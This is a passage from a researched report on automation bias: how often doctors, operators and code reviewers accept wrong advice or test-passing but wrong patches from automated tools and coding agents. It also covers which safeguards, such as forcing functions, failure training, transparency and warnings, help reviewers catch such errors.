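The point about the valve is decisive for suggested fixes, because if the aid never gave bad advice, the crews had no chance to follow any. The experiment is useful evidence that experienced operators can stay alert while a machine helps them, but it doesn't show whether they would catch a wrong recommendation. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex real work.

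### Recommendations with and without extra information

A recommendation usually comes with more information than a warning, so comparing them can confuse the effect of being told what to do with the effect of knowing more. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separates these effects. Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission in a series. Some saw no additional information about the vehicles, some saw a medium amount and some saw a lot. Everyone worked both with and without a recommendation, and both the information and the recommendations were sometimes inaccurate.

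Recommendations made people faster and more accurate overall, but worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate information. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that people choose correctly in 75 of 100 missions without help, and that an aid is right in 90. If they follow the aid in 86 of those 90 missions and overrule it in 4 of the 10 where it is wrong, they get 90 right, 15 more than without help. But they would have got 7 or 8 of those last 10 right by themselves, instead of 4.

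An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would see an improvement and have no reason to look further. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of those ten missions.

The researchers concluded that people examined the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but that it significantly improved their choices only when they had one. This counts against simply withholding the recommendation and supplying more facts.

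### Wrong advice in medicine

Studies of doctors seldom compare a warning with a recommendation. They mostly compare good advice with bad, or advice with none, but they do show that bad advice can mislead trained professionals too. In *Automation Bias*, a systematic review of 74 studies, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%.

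Goddard and colleagues later asked 26 general practitioners to prescribe for 20 written cases, first unaided and then with computer advice that was sometimes wrong. After seeing the advice, the doctors changed a wrong prescription to a right one in about 13% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in about 5%. The advice improved their prescribing overall, but some patients would have been worse off. Because the doctors had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, the 5% may be lower than it would be for doctors who see the advice first.

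Warnings can mislead too. Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing*, had 120 medical students prescribe with correct alerts, with incorrect alerts, and with no alerts. Correct alerts prevented many errors. When the software failed to flag a dangerous prescription, the students missed more errors than they did without the software, and they also acted on false alarms. Like the diagnoses in the life-support simulation, a drug alert implies an action even if it doesn't recommend one, since the obvious response is not to prescribe the drug.

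Language models give doctors advice that is longer and more persuasive than an alert. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 had completed a course on using AI that covered the need to evaluate its output critically. No group worked without the model, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice but doesn't show whether the misled doctors would have done better alone.

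## Do code reviewers catch wrong fixes?

Reviewers often miss wrong fixes that pass the tests. In the most direct experiment so far, student developers who received a wrong but test-passing patch submitted a faulty one about two-thirds of the time, even though they rated the wrong patches lower than correct ones. Field studies from 2025 and 2026 show that developers often approve agents' code quickly and without an independent reviewer, but they don't show how many wrong fixes get through, which hardly anyone has measured.

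### Four starting points for the same bugs

Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, gave 40 computer science students four bugs each from open-source Java projects. The students had about 30 minutes per bug, with access to the code and the tests. They got no help with one bug. For the other three, they got the project developers' own fix, a correct fix from a repair tool, or an overfitting fix from a repair tool. All of these patches passed all the tests, although the overfitting ones were wrong. The students didn't know where a patch came from or whether it was correct, but the researchers warned them that it might not help and that passing the tests did not prove a bug was fixed.

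| What the student received | Submitted a correct patch | Submitted an overfitting patch | Submitted a patch that failed the tests | Submitted nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 15 (37.5%) | 6 (15%) | 4 (10%) | 15 (37.5%) |
| Overfitting fix | 8 (20%) | 27 (67.5%) | 2 (5%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| Correct fix from a tool | 44 (98%) | 0 | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Developers' fix | 39 (89%) | 4 (9%) | 0 | 1 (2%) |

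(The rows add up to 169 because one bug's correct tool fix was identical to the developers' fix, so its nine sessions count in both of the last two rows.)

In the last two rows combined, students who had a correct suggestion submitted a correct patch 93.3% of the time. Those with an overfitting suggestion submitted 21 more overfitting patches than those with no suggestion, 7 fewer correct patches and 2 fewer that failed the tests, and 12 fewer of them gave up. So the wrong suggestions mostly replaced visible failures, not correct fixes. This is still bad for security, because an overfitting fix takes a bug off the list of unfixed bugs, where a visible failure would have left it.

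### The 14,000% gain

The paper's best-known figure is that a correct suggestion from a tool raises the odds of success by 14,000%. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. With no suggestion, 15 students succeeded and 25 did not, so the odds were 15/25, or 0.6. With a correct suggestion, the odds were 44/1, about 73 times as high. The paper's statistical model, which also adjusts for differences between students and between bugs, puts the ratio at e^4.94, or about 140, hence the 14,000%.

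In one place the paper wrongly describes this as making students 140 times more likely to submit a correct patch. The success rate rose from 37.5% to 98%, which is 2.6 times as high. Odds ratios also become unstable when nearly everyone succeeds. If one more student given a correct fix had failed, the unadjusted odds ratio would have dropped from 73 to 36.

The paper also reports that a wrong suggestion cuts the odds of success by 65%. The success rate fell from 37.5% to 20%, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08). The rise in overfitting patches, from 15% to 67.5%, was far too large to attribute to chance. The 14,000% and 65% figures aren't comparable measures of benefit and harm, because odds can rise without limit but can't fall by more than 100%. It is fairer to compare the changes in success rate, which rose by 60 percentage points with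 a correct fix and fell by 17.5 with a wrong one. Which effect matters more depends on how often the tool is wrong.

### Students doubted the wrong patches and used them anyway

After each bug, the students rated the suggested fix out of 10. Correct tool-generated fixes averaged 8.75, developers' fixes 8.17 and overfitting fixes 6.05. One student thought an overfitting patch was "treating symptoms rather than disease". But replacing a patch was much harder than doubting it, because students had to find a better fix in limited time when the suggested one already passed every test.

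Students given wrong patches spent an average of 23.5 minutes on those bugs, nearly as long as students with no suggestion (24.9 minutes) and longer than those given a correct tool fix (19.6) or the developers' fix (16.6). The length of a review is therefore weak evidence that it succeeded.

Understanding the bug seems to have mattered more. When asked to explain what had caused each bug, students failed to show that they understood it in 30% of sessions with a correct suggestion and 75% of sessions with a wrong one. A correct patch probably helps to explain a bug because it points to the real cause, while a wrong patch points somewhere else.

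More experienced students were no better at spotting bad suggestions and no more likely to fix the bugs. This result is limited because all 40 participants were students, with a median of six years' programming and less than two years of Java, and none had worked on the projects. A maintainer with ten years on the same code might do much better. The students also liked the suggestions and put their likelihood of using such a tool at 9 out of 10, so user satisfaction is not a sign that the fixes are good.

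### Two earlier experiments

In 2014, Tao, Kim and colleagues, in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, found much the same pattern with older tools. They recruited 95 students, software engineers and online workers to fix five Java bugs. Some participants learned only which method contained the bug, which makes them a fair stand-in for developers who receive a flag without a fix. Others saw a generated patch that developers and students in a previous survey had ranked as the better or the worse of two. All the patches passed the tests. Here, in simplified form, are the two for one of the bugs, a crash that happened when a lookup returned −1 as the position of a string:

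```java
// Original
lhs = strings[position];

// Higher-ranked patch
if (position >= 0 && position < strings.length)
    lhs = strings[position];

// Lower-ranked patch
lhs = ((Scriptable) lhs).getDefaultValue(null);
```

The lower-ranked patch stops looking up the string at all, even when the position is valid.

Participants got 48% of their submissions right when they knew only the bug's location, 71% when given a higher-ranked patch, and 33% when given a lower-ranked one. So people did worse with a bad fix than with a flag alone. But the patches were ranked by how acceptable people found them, which mixes correctness with style.

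Letting developers compare several patches may not protect them from wrong fixes. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) gave 12 programmers from MIT's doctoral programme two bugs to fix. Half were told the exact line that contained each bug. The other half got five patches per bug, all of which passed the tests but only one of which was correct. The group with patches was neither faster nor more often right. Seven of its 12 submissions were supplied patches with no changes, and most of those seven were wrong.

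The participants spent only about a fifth of their time looking at the patches, and they avoided any that made a drastic change. For a bug in PHP's string comparison, that was a mistake:

```c
if ((len > s1_len - offset) && !(1)) {            // correct
if ((len > s1_len - offset) && !((ht == 4))) {    // wrong
```

The first line disables a block of code that PHP's developers deleted to fix the bug, though it looks absurd because its condition can never be true. Participants spent about 3% of their time on patches of this kind. With only twelve participants, the study can't show that a choice of patches never helps, but it does show that a list of patches doesn't guarantee a useful comparison.

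### Labels change people's choices

Participants in all three experiments were trying to fix a bug, whereas a reviewer has to judge a finished patch. Papotti and colleagues asked 72 master's students to examine patches from several repair tools for seven Java vulnerabilities and mark each one correct, partially correct or wrong. The students recognised 43% of the wrong patches and only 24% of the correct ones. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work.

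Much of this was caution, since the students seldom called any patch correct. They approved only 11% of the wrong patches and were about twice as likely to approve a correct one, so their approval was some evidence that a patch was correct. But anyone who relied on these reviewers would have rejected three-quarters of the good fixes.

The students also chose one patch to adopt for each vulnerability. The researchers then told them which patches came from a tool that specialised in security, and let them choose again. One group got true labels and the other got made-up ones. Both groups tended to switch to the patches labelled as coming from the security tool. The true labels were no more helpful than the false ones, because the real security tool had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities. Among students given the true labels, 17 switches were from a correct patch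 to a wrong one, and 36 were from one wrong patch to another.

Iannone and colleagues tested whether people judge a patch differently when told that a language model wrote it. Their 93 participants, 79 students and 14 professionals, compared two patches for each of four Java vulnerabilities and picked the better one. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all the patches, but the researchers then told participants that a language model had written one patch in each pair and a person the other, and let them change their choices.

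| Participants | Switched after hearing that a model wrote their choice | Switched after hearing that a person wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 of 158 (19.0%) | 10 of 158 (6.3%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| Everyone | 32 of 186 (17.2%) | 12 of 186 (6.5%) |

The AI label made participants less likely to choose a patch, and the security label made them more likely to. In both cases they changed their minds because of what they had been told about the author, since the code stayed the same. Distrust of AI could be useful if it made people look at the code again. Some participants may have done so, since they gave new technical reasons for their final choice. Others openly said that they trusted the human more.

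The sample of 14 professionals making 56 decisions was too small to rule out an effect as large as the students', although the professionals appeared unaffected. The experiment also didn't test whether reviewers catch wrong fixes, because the researchers had checked by hand that every patch worked, so no one could choose a dangerous one.

The study does show what reviewers look for once they believe the patches work. When asked what had influenced them, 86% of participants rated readability at least 4 out of 5, and 82% rated code comments that highly. In their written explanations, students mentioned security most often, while professionals mentioned how easy the code was to understand in 43% of their answers and security in only 27%. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took security for granted because they knew the patches had passed the relevant tests. If so, passed tests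 may lead experienced reviewers to stop looking for faults that tests miss. Clear comments don't protect reviewers either, because a language model can explain a wrong patch as fluently as a right one.

### When a quick approval is justified

Rubber-stamping is easy to confuse with efficient reviewing. Suppose two reviewers each get 100 patches, five of them wrong. Both spend a minute on each patch and reject five, but one rejects the five wrong patches while the other rejects five good ones because of their formatting. Their records of time, comments and approvals would look the same.

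A quick look can be enough to check a fix. Someone who knows the database driver can tell in seconds whether a patch uses the right placeholder in an SQL query. A reviewer can also rely on another person's check, such as a test that the repair tool had no access to, as long as the reviewer would have rejected the patch if that test had failed.

A good track record is a weaker reason to review patches less closely. A team that has accepted 200 of a tool's patches without trouble can reasonably spend less time on the next one only if someone looked for problems in those 200. Once the team stops checking, bad patches no longer show up in the record. The record also has to cover the same kind of problem. The model that Al-Maamari tested could fix some infinite loops but no input-validation flaws, so its success with loops would have been a bad reason to trust its fixes for input validation.

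The two kinds of approval differ in whether the decision depends on the fix being right. Eladawy and colleagues measured this for the students who couldn't explain the bug. Those students submitted a patch based on the suggestion in 20 of 27 cases when it was correct and 23 of 30 when it was wrong, or roughly three-quarters of the time either way. Any checks they made had no visible effect on whether they used a correct suggestion or a wrong one.

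### Reviews of agents' code on GitHub

Public projects on GitHub offer far more data than any experiment, but researchers can rarely tell which merged changes were wrong, so they measure approvals, comments and speed instead. Most of these studies cover every kind of pull request that coding agents write, not only fixes. Several also use the same dataset, AIDev, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Its pull requests date from the first seven months of 2025, so the agents are old.

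Many changes get no independent review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person to examine the code was the developer who had asked for the change. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. But if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer rather than the author, agents' code appears to get more independent review than human code.

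The same study found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes.

Studies differ on how much discussion agents' code attracts. Agarwal and colleagues found that it drew less discussion than human code and was merged several times faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more comments for four of the five agents it covered and only slightly faster merges, but both differences were negligible by the usual statistical standards. Comment counts are also unreliable because bots comment on pull requests, which can make a review look busier than it was.

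Projects accept some agent-written changes within minutes. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), the median time to merge was 0.03 hours, or about two minutes, for agent-written performance improvements and 2.65 hours for human-written ones. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports a median decision time of under an hour for pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 13 hours for those from GitHub's Copilot. Projects merged 83% of Codex's requests and 43% of Copilot's. Two minutes is too short to review most performance changes, but the developer may have read the code before opening the pull request, which GitHub would not record.

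Developers don't accept every fix that AI agents propose. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects merged 64% of agents' fixes, compared with 84% of the agents' documentation changes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 46% of the fixes in its sample were rejected. Those rejected for bad implementation had a median of 103 changed lines for the reviewer to read before finding the problem.

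A rejection doesn't always mean that the reviewer caught a mistake. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), which looked at Claude Code, found that most rejections had other causes, such as someone else having already made the change or the pull request being too big. A study by Peralta and colleagues, cited in a later paper on follow-up fixes, found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests.

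### Do reviewers become less careful over time?

The best field evidence of rubber-stamping comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, and compared the earliest tenth of their reviews with the latest tenth.

| | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
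| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Reviewers did not become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 38% in January 2025 to 29% in June. Agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, so they weren't obviously getting easier to review. Approval of them rose with each reviewer's experience and had little relation to the date, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to better agents.

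Yu, Jia and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents more would have approved more patches but inspected them just as closely, whereas these reviewers commented less. That argument is weak, because comments mostly record the problems a reviewer finds. If the patches had improved, a reviewer who read every line would also have approved more and commented less. People may also learn which jobs an agent does well and stop giving it the others. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality over time, and without one the data fit both explanations.

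Reviewers also took longer to respond. Their median wait rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 in the second. The wait is measured from the opening of the pull request to the review, so the increase probably reflects a growing backlog rather than slower reading. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, looked for signs of declining effort in the wording of the comments. Reviewers differed too much for any one fixed measure to work, since some concentrated on naming and others on tests or documentation.

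Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict between these results and their finding that unreviewed merges became rarer, but both could be true. Yu, Jia and colleagues' data end in July 2025, about when the share of unreviewed merges began to fall. The studies also measure different things, and a project can review every change while its reviews become more cursory.

In Meta's randomised trials, reviewers slowed down to check the patches until the company collapsed the patches on their screens. This presumably removed much of the reviewers' checking along with the delay, leaving whoever wrote the change to vet the patch alone. Maddila and colleagues designed the trials around review time, so the results can't show whether reviewers had been catching mistakes in those extra minutes.

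### Problems found after the merge

There are few direct figures on how often projects reverse machine-written fixes. The nearest substitute is a count of merged changes that soon needed another fix. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched for later pull requests that repaired a specific fault in an earlier one. They used a language model to classify each candidate, and when it identified a repair, a human agreed 90% of the time.

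Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged changes needed such a repair, compared with 2.34% of human-written changes. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). About half of the repairs came in the first week. These figures cover all kinds of changes, and we can't tell from them whether agents made more mistakes or reviewers missed more of them. They also include only faults that someone noticed, so most incomplete security fixes would be missing.

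When they were merged, changes that later needed repair looked almost the same as those that didn't, except that within a project they tended to have taken more commits to finish. The agent that wrote the faulty change also wrote about 70% of the repairs, so reviewers then usually had to judge another patch from the same agent.

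## Which safeguards make people check suggested fixes?

Warning people that a tool makes mistakes does little to stop them accepting its wrong advice. Letting them see it fail works better, at least in the laboratory, and so does making them think about the problem before they see its answer. Explanations mostly make people more willing to agree. Much of this evidence comes from tasks very different from coding, such as planning meals and choosing job applicants.

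### What a safeguard has to change

A good safeguard makes people accept fewer wrong fixes without making them accept fewer correct ones. Suppose that a tool suggests 100 fixes, 80 of them correct, and a team tries three safeguards. (The figures are invented.)

| | Correct fixes accepted (of 80) | Wrong fixes accepted (of 20) | All fixes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 76 | 14 | 90 |
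| Safeguard A | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| Safeguard B | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Safeguard C | 80 | 10 | 90 |

A and B both cut acceptance from 90 to 80, but A stops mostly good fixes, while B stops ten bad ones. C stops four bad fixes, yet appears to do nothing if judged by the acceptance rate. Trust ratings have the same weakness. They may fall because people have learned to spot the tool's errors, or because people have become wary of everything it produces. Researchers can tell these apart only if they know which suggestions were wrong, so experiments with planted errors are the most useful.

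### Training that includes failures

Manzey's laboratory in Berlin used a life-support simulation to test whether people check an automated aid more carefully after seeing it fail. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants in one early experiment and 75% in another followed a wrong diagnosis.

The higher figure comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), which tested 23 engineering students. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults in training. In the test that followed, the aid missed two more faults and then misdiagnosed the last fault.

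| | Only warned | Warned, and had seen missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Seeing missed alarms made students much better at noticing the next one. The warned group did as well after a single missed alarm during the test. But neither group learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues had found the reverse in an earlier experiment. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but watched no more closely for missed alarms.

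When a tool performs one function badly, people seem to lose trust in that function but not in the others. If so, a developer who knows that a scanner misses vulnerabilities may be no more suspicious of its patches. Seeing patches that fail to compile may also do little to prepare developers for one that compiles and passes the tests but is wrong.

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half of the 88 students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it made another at the end, 2 of those 44 students (5%) followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 (20%) who had never seen it fail. Students who had seen the early failure also checked the correct diagnoses in between more thoroughly. They opened 97% of the readings needed to verify them, compared with 92% in the other group, and did not take measurably longer. They kept checking even as their trust in the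 aid slowly recovered.

It is less clear how long the protection lasts. Some students saw 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and others saw 20.

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | Followed the wrong diagnosis, no earlier failure | Followed it, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Most of the benefit came from the short sessions. These numbers are too small to show whether the protection lasts, which matters because a developer may see far more than 20 good patches between bad ones. The experiment also didn't measure whether students who had seen a failure rejected more correct diagnoses.

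Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, was more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The two findings are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated, since two students still followed the second wrong diagnosis.

Programming teachers have begun to use a similar idea. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a platform that plants small, realistic bugs in AI-written code for students to find and repair. This exposes students to the right kind of failure, because the code itself is wrong. However, the study covers how students respond to the bugs, how they repair them and what they think of the exercise, not whether they later catch more wrong code in ordinary work.

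A software company could try the same thing by slipping known bad patches into its review queue and blocking them from merging. It would also learn how many wrong fixes its reviewers approve, which it can't learn from ordinary review records.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people reason about a problem before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. The participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

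| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing functions did not differ significantly. Together they cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed by 16 percentage points (Cohen's d = 0.36, or about a third of a standard deviation). The increase in right answers, from 8% to 27%, was a larger effect (d = 0.66). But people without the AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the forcing functions restored slightly less than half of the accuracy lost with the AI.

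Forcing functions also seem to have made participants do worse when the AI was right. An improvement of 19 points on a quarter of the questions should have raised the overall score by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. These averages imply that, when the AI was right, participants with a forcing function picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%. That gap is small enough to be chance. If it is real, forcing functions make people reject some good advice along with the bad, and they are worth using mainly where accepting a wrong fix does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

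Participants rated the systems with forcing functions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted these systems slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but these differences weren't significant. In general, the people who trusted the AI most, and most wanted to use it, did worst on the questions where it was wrong. A company that chose the design users preferred could easily pick the one that lets more errors through.

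For code, a 30-second wait would take little of a developer's time. Making developers write their own fix first would use up most of the time that the tool is supposed to save. Asking them for one sentence on the cause of the bug before showing the patch would be quicker. Eladawy and colleagues found that most students with a wrong patch couldn't explain the bug, so the question would at least target a known weakness. But even people who write a full answer first can be misled. The general practitioners in Goddard's experiment wrote a prescription before they saw the computer's advice, and some still changed a right answer to a wrong one.

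The type of question matters too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people use an AI system for writing tasks. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the AI's plan, some had to answer a what-if question about changing a step, and some had to do both. The assumptions question reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Asking both was no better and may have been worse. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if question was more helpful.

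Asking reviewers to write down what a patch assumes could help them catch many bad patches. The patch that accepted only letters in a customer's name assumed that names contain nothing else. A reviewer who had to write that down would have a good chance of thinking of a name with a hyphen, such as Anne-Marie.

Teachers have tried a similar safeguard with beginners. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which learners had to explain their reasoning before they received AI-generated code. This kept them engaged and discouraged passive copying. The requirement was meant to help people learn, though, which is a different task from catching wrong patches.

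### Showing the tool's reasoning

People might spot a tool's mistakes if they could see how it reached its recommendation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested this with 131 students, who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A recommender picked the better vehicle 75% of the time. In half of the missions, a chart also showed how the recommender had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had considered.

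The study measured two quantities from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell right advice from wrong advice from how inclined they are to agree:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H and F are the shares of correct and wrong advice, respectively, that people accept, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and a lower c means they are more inclined to accept advice.

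The chart led the students to accept more of the correct advice, which raised H, but it left F essentially unchanged. They caught no more of the wrong advice, even though the chart contained the evidence against it. For example, if the recommender had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its calculation. The rise in H increased d′, meaning the students' decisions became more accurate, and lowered c, meaning they became more inclined to agree. They also decided faster and trusted the recommender more.

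The same paper cites a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people *less* likely to reject wrong advice.

### Showing the tool's confidence

About half of the students also saw a label with the recommender's confidence, either "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers had explained meant 90% and 60%. Overall, the labels had no effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

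When the label showed lower confidence, the students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice. When it showed higher confidence, they rejected less of both, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Confidence information did help pilots dealing with icing in an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter. Those who saw it were less likely to follow wrong advice. The results may differ because low-confidence advice was less accurate in the pilots' experiment. It was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it, and some reported doing so. In the 2024 study, lower-confidence advice was right 60% of the time, so rejecting all of it would have been wrong more often than right.

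A confidence label on a patch would be most useful if it marked patches that are probably wrong. If a label only marks a patch as slightly riskier than usual, the reviewer still has to work out whether the patch is wrong.

### Can a good explanation help a wrong fix pass?

Explanations of code also increase trust, but the available experiments don't show how they affect errors. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine real changes to a Python project. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended a decision on each change. Participants saw the recommendation alone, with a list of reasons, or with the list and further explanations attached to individual pieces of code.

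Average trust was 3.41 out of 5 with no reasons, 3.77 with reasons and 3.99 with the full explanations. Only the difference between the first and last was statistically significant. Agreement with the AI was highest, at 89%, for the version with reasons. Gao and colleagues suggest that the full explanations may have led people to question the AI more. This would be useful if they were questioning its wrong recommendations, but the agreement score doesn't separate those from the right ones. A fault in the randomisation also paired some sets of tasks with some versions more often than others, so part of the difference may come from the tasks.

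Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave programmers JavaScript solutions with or without AI-generated comments and measured how closely the programmers' final code resembled the AI's. The comments significantly influenced how much of the code people adopted, whatever their expertise. This again measures adoption, not whether people adopted the right code.

The most direct warning comes second-hand from *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), which cites earlier research showing that explanations increase reliance on AI recommendations even when the explanations are incorrect. The readers who chose between patches also valued clear comments, so a persuasive explanation probably helps some wrong fixes pass review. An experiment that attached good and poor explanations to the same wrong patches would test this.

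An explanation can also be true and still mislead. For the Spring AI patches that escaped quotation marks but kept the dangerous evaluator, a tool could accurately explain that the change "prevents input from breaking out of the quoted string". The reviewer would also need to know what else could reach the evaluator, which an explanation of the edit might not cover.

It would probably be more useful to show reviewers something they can judge for themselves, such as an input that the program handles differently after the patch. For the bad `range()` patch, they might be shown that `range(9.9, '0')` used to crash and now raises an error. Someone who knows PHP would see that both behaviours are wrong.

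### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

The easiest safeguards to add are a notice that the tool can be wrong and a reminder that the user is responsible. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested both on 93 people, most of them psychology students. For each of two jobs, participants had to choose the best five of ten applicants with help from an AI dashboard that overrated two applicants and underrated one.

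One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Reminded of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
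| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions (of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning made people check more, and they believed they had chosen better applicants, but their choices were not significantly better. The warning didn't specify where to check. For the second job, people did most of their extra checking in transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, where the dashboard's errors weren't visible.

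The reminder had no significant effect on checking or choices, although people who received it reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Earlier research found that people perform better when they are accountable for how they decide, but not when they are accountable for the outcome. Participants in experiments also tend to expect to be evaluated, so the other groups may have felt responsible too.

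The test could have missed a small benefit, because even the group with basic instructions chose more than four of the five right applicants. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect much from the notices that software companies attach to suggested fixes. These notices tell developers to review the code and say that the decision is theirs. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, between a third and a half of the students followed the wrong diagnosis even though they had been explicitly told to check every one.

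### What developers ask for

In *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair*, Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 103 software practitioners about what would make them trust automatically generated patches. The most popular request was for more tests, which 93% said would increase their trust. Most also wanted to see how much of the code the tests covered (76%) and where the tool had located the fault (85%). In response to an open-ended question about other evidence they would like, ten people mentioned a summary of the cause and the fix, and three mentioned a test report.

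These answers show what would make developers more willing to use a tool, which may not be what would help them reject its mistakes. Tests can do both, but only if the tool hasn't already used them to choose the patch. Showing the fault's location helps when the location is right, but a wrong one may lead the reviewer to look in the same wrong place as the patch.

The respondents also wanted few patches. About 72% would look at no more than five before losing interest, and another 22% would stop at ten. A short list saves time only if it contains a correct patch, and in 2021 it usually didn't. In the same paper, the researchers tested five repair tools on 60 bugs with a one-hour limit. The best tool placed a correct patch among its first ten for only eight bugs, even though they had given it the location of the fix. Today's tools do much better, but Cambronero's experiment showed that people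 can choose badly even when one of the five patches they see is correct.

The biggest conflict is over effort. Of the 103 respondents, 71 wanted very little interaction with the tool after giving it the initial information, and only 3 imagined a lot of back-and-forth. A forcing function interrupts people by design, so many respondents would probably dislike it. A smaller interruption had more support, with 58% willing to tell a tool whether the program's behaviour on a generated test was right or wrong. For `range(9.9, '0')`, they would decide, before accepting the patch, whether PHP should return ten numbers or an error. Most respondents would answer no more than ten such questions.

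## Who is responsible when an accepted fix does harm?

An approved fix carries a reviewer's name, so the reviewer is the easiest person to blame when it does harm, even though the toolmaker and the employer may have had more influence over whether the fix was safe. New European rules will let some injured people claim compensation from a software maker even if someone else was also careless, but the rules exclude much of the harm that a bad security patch is likely to do.

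### One patch and four parties

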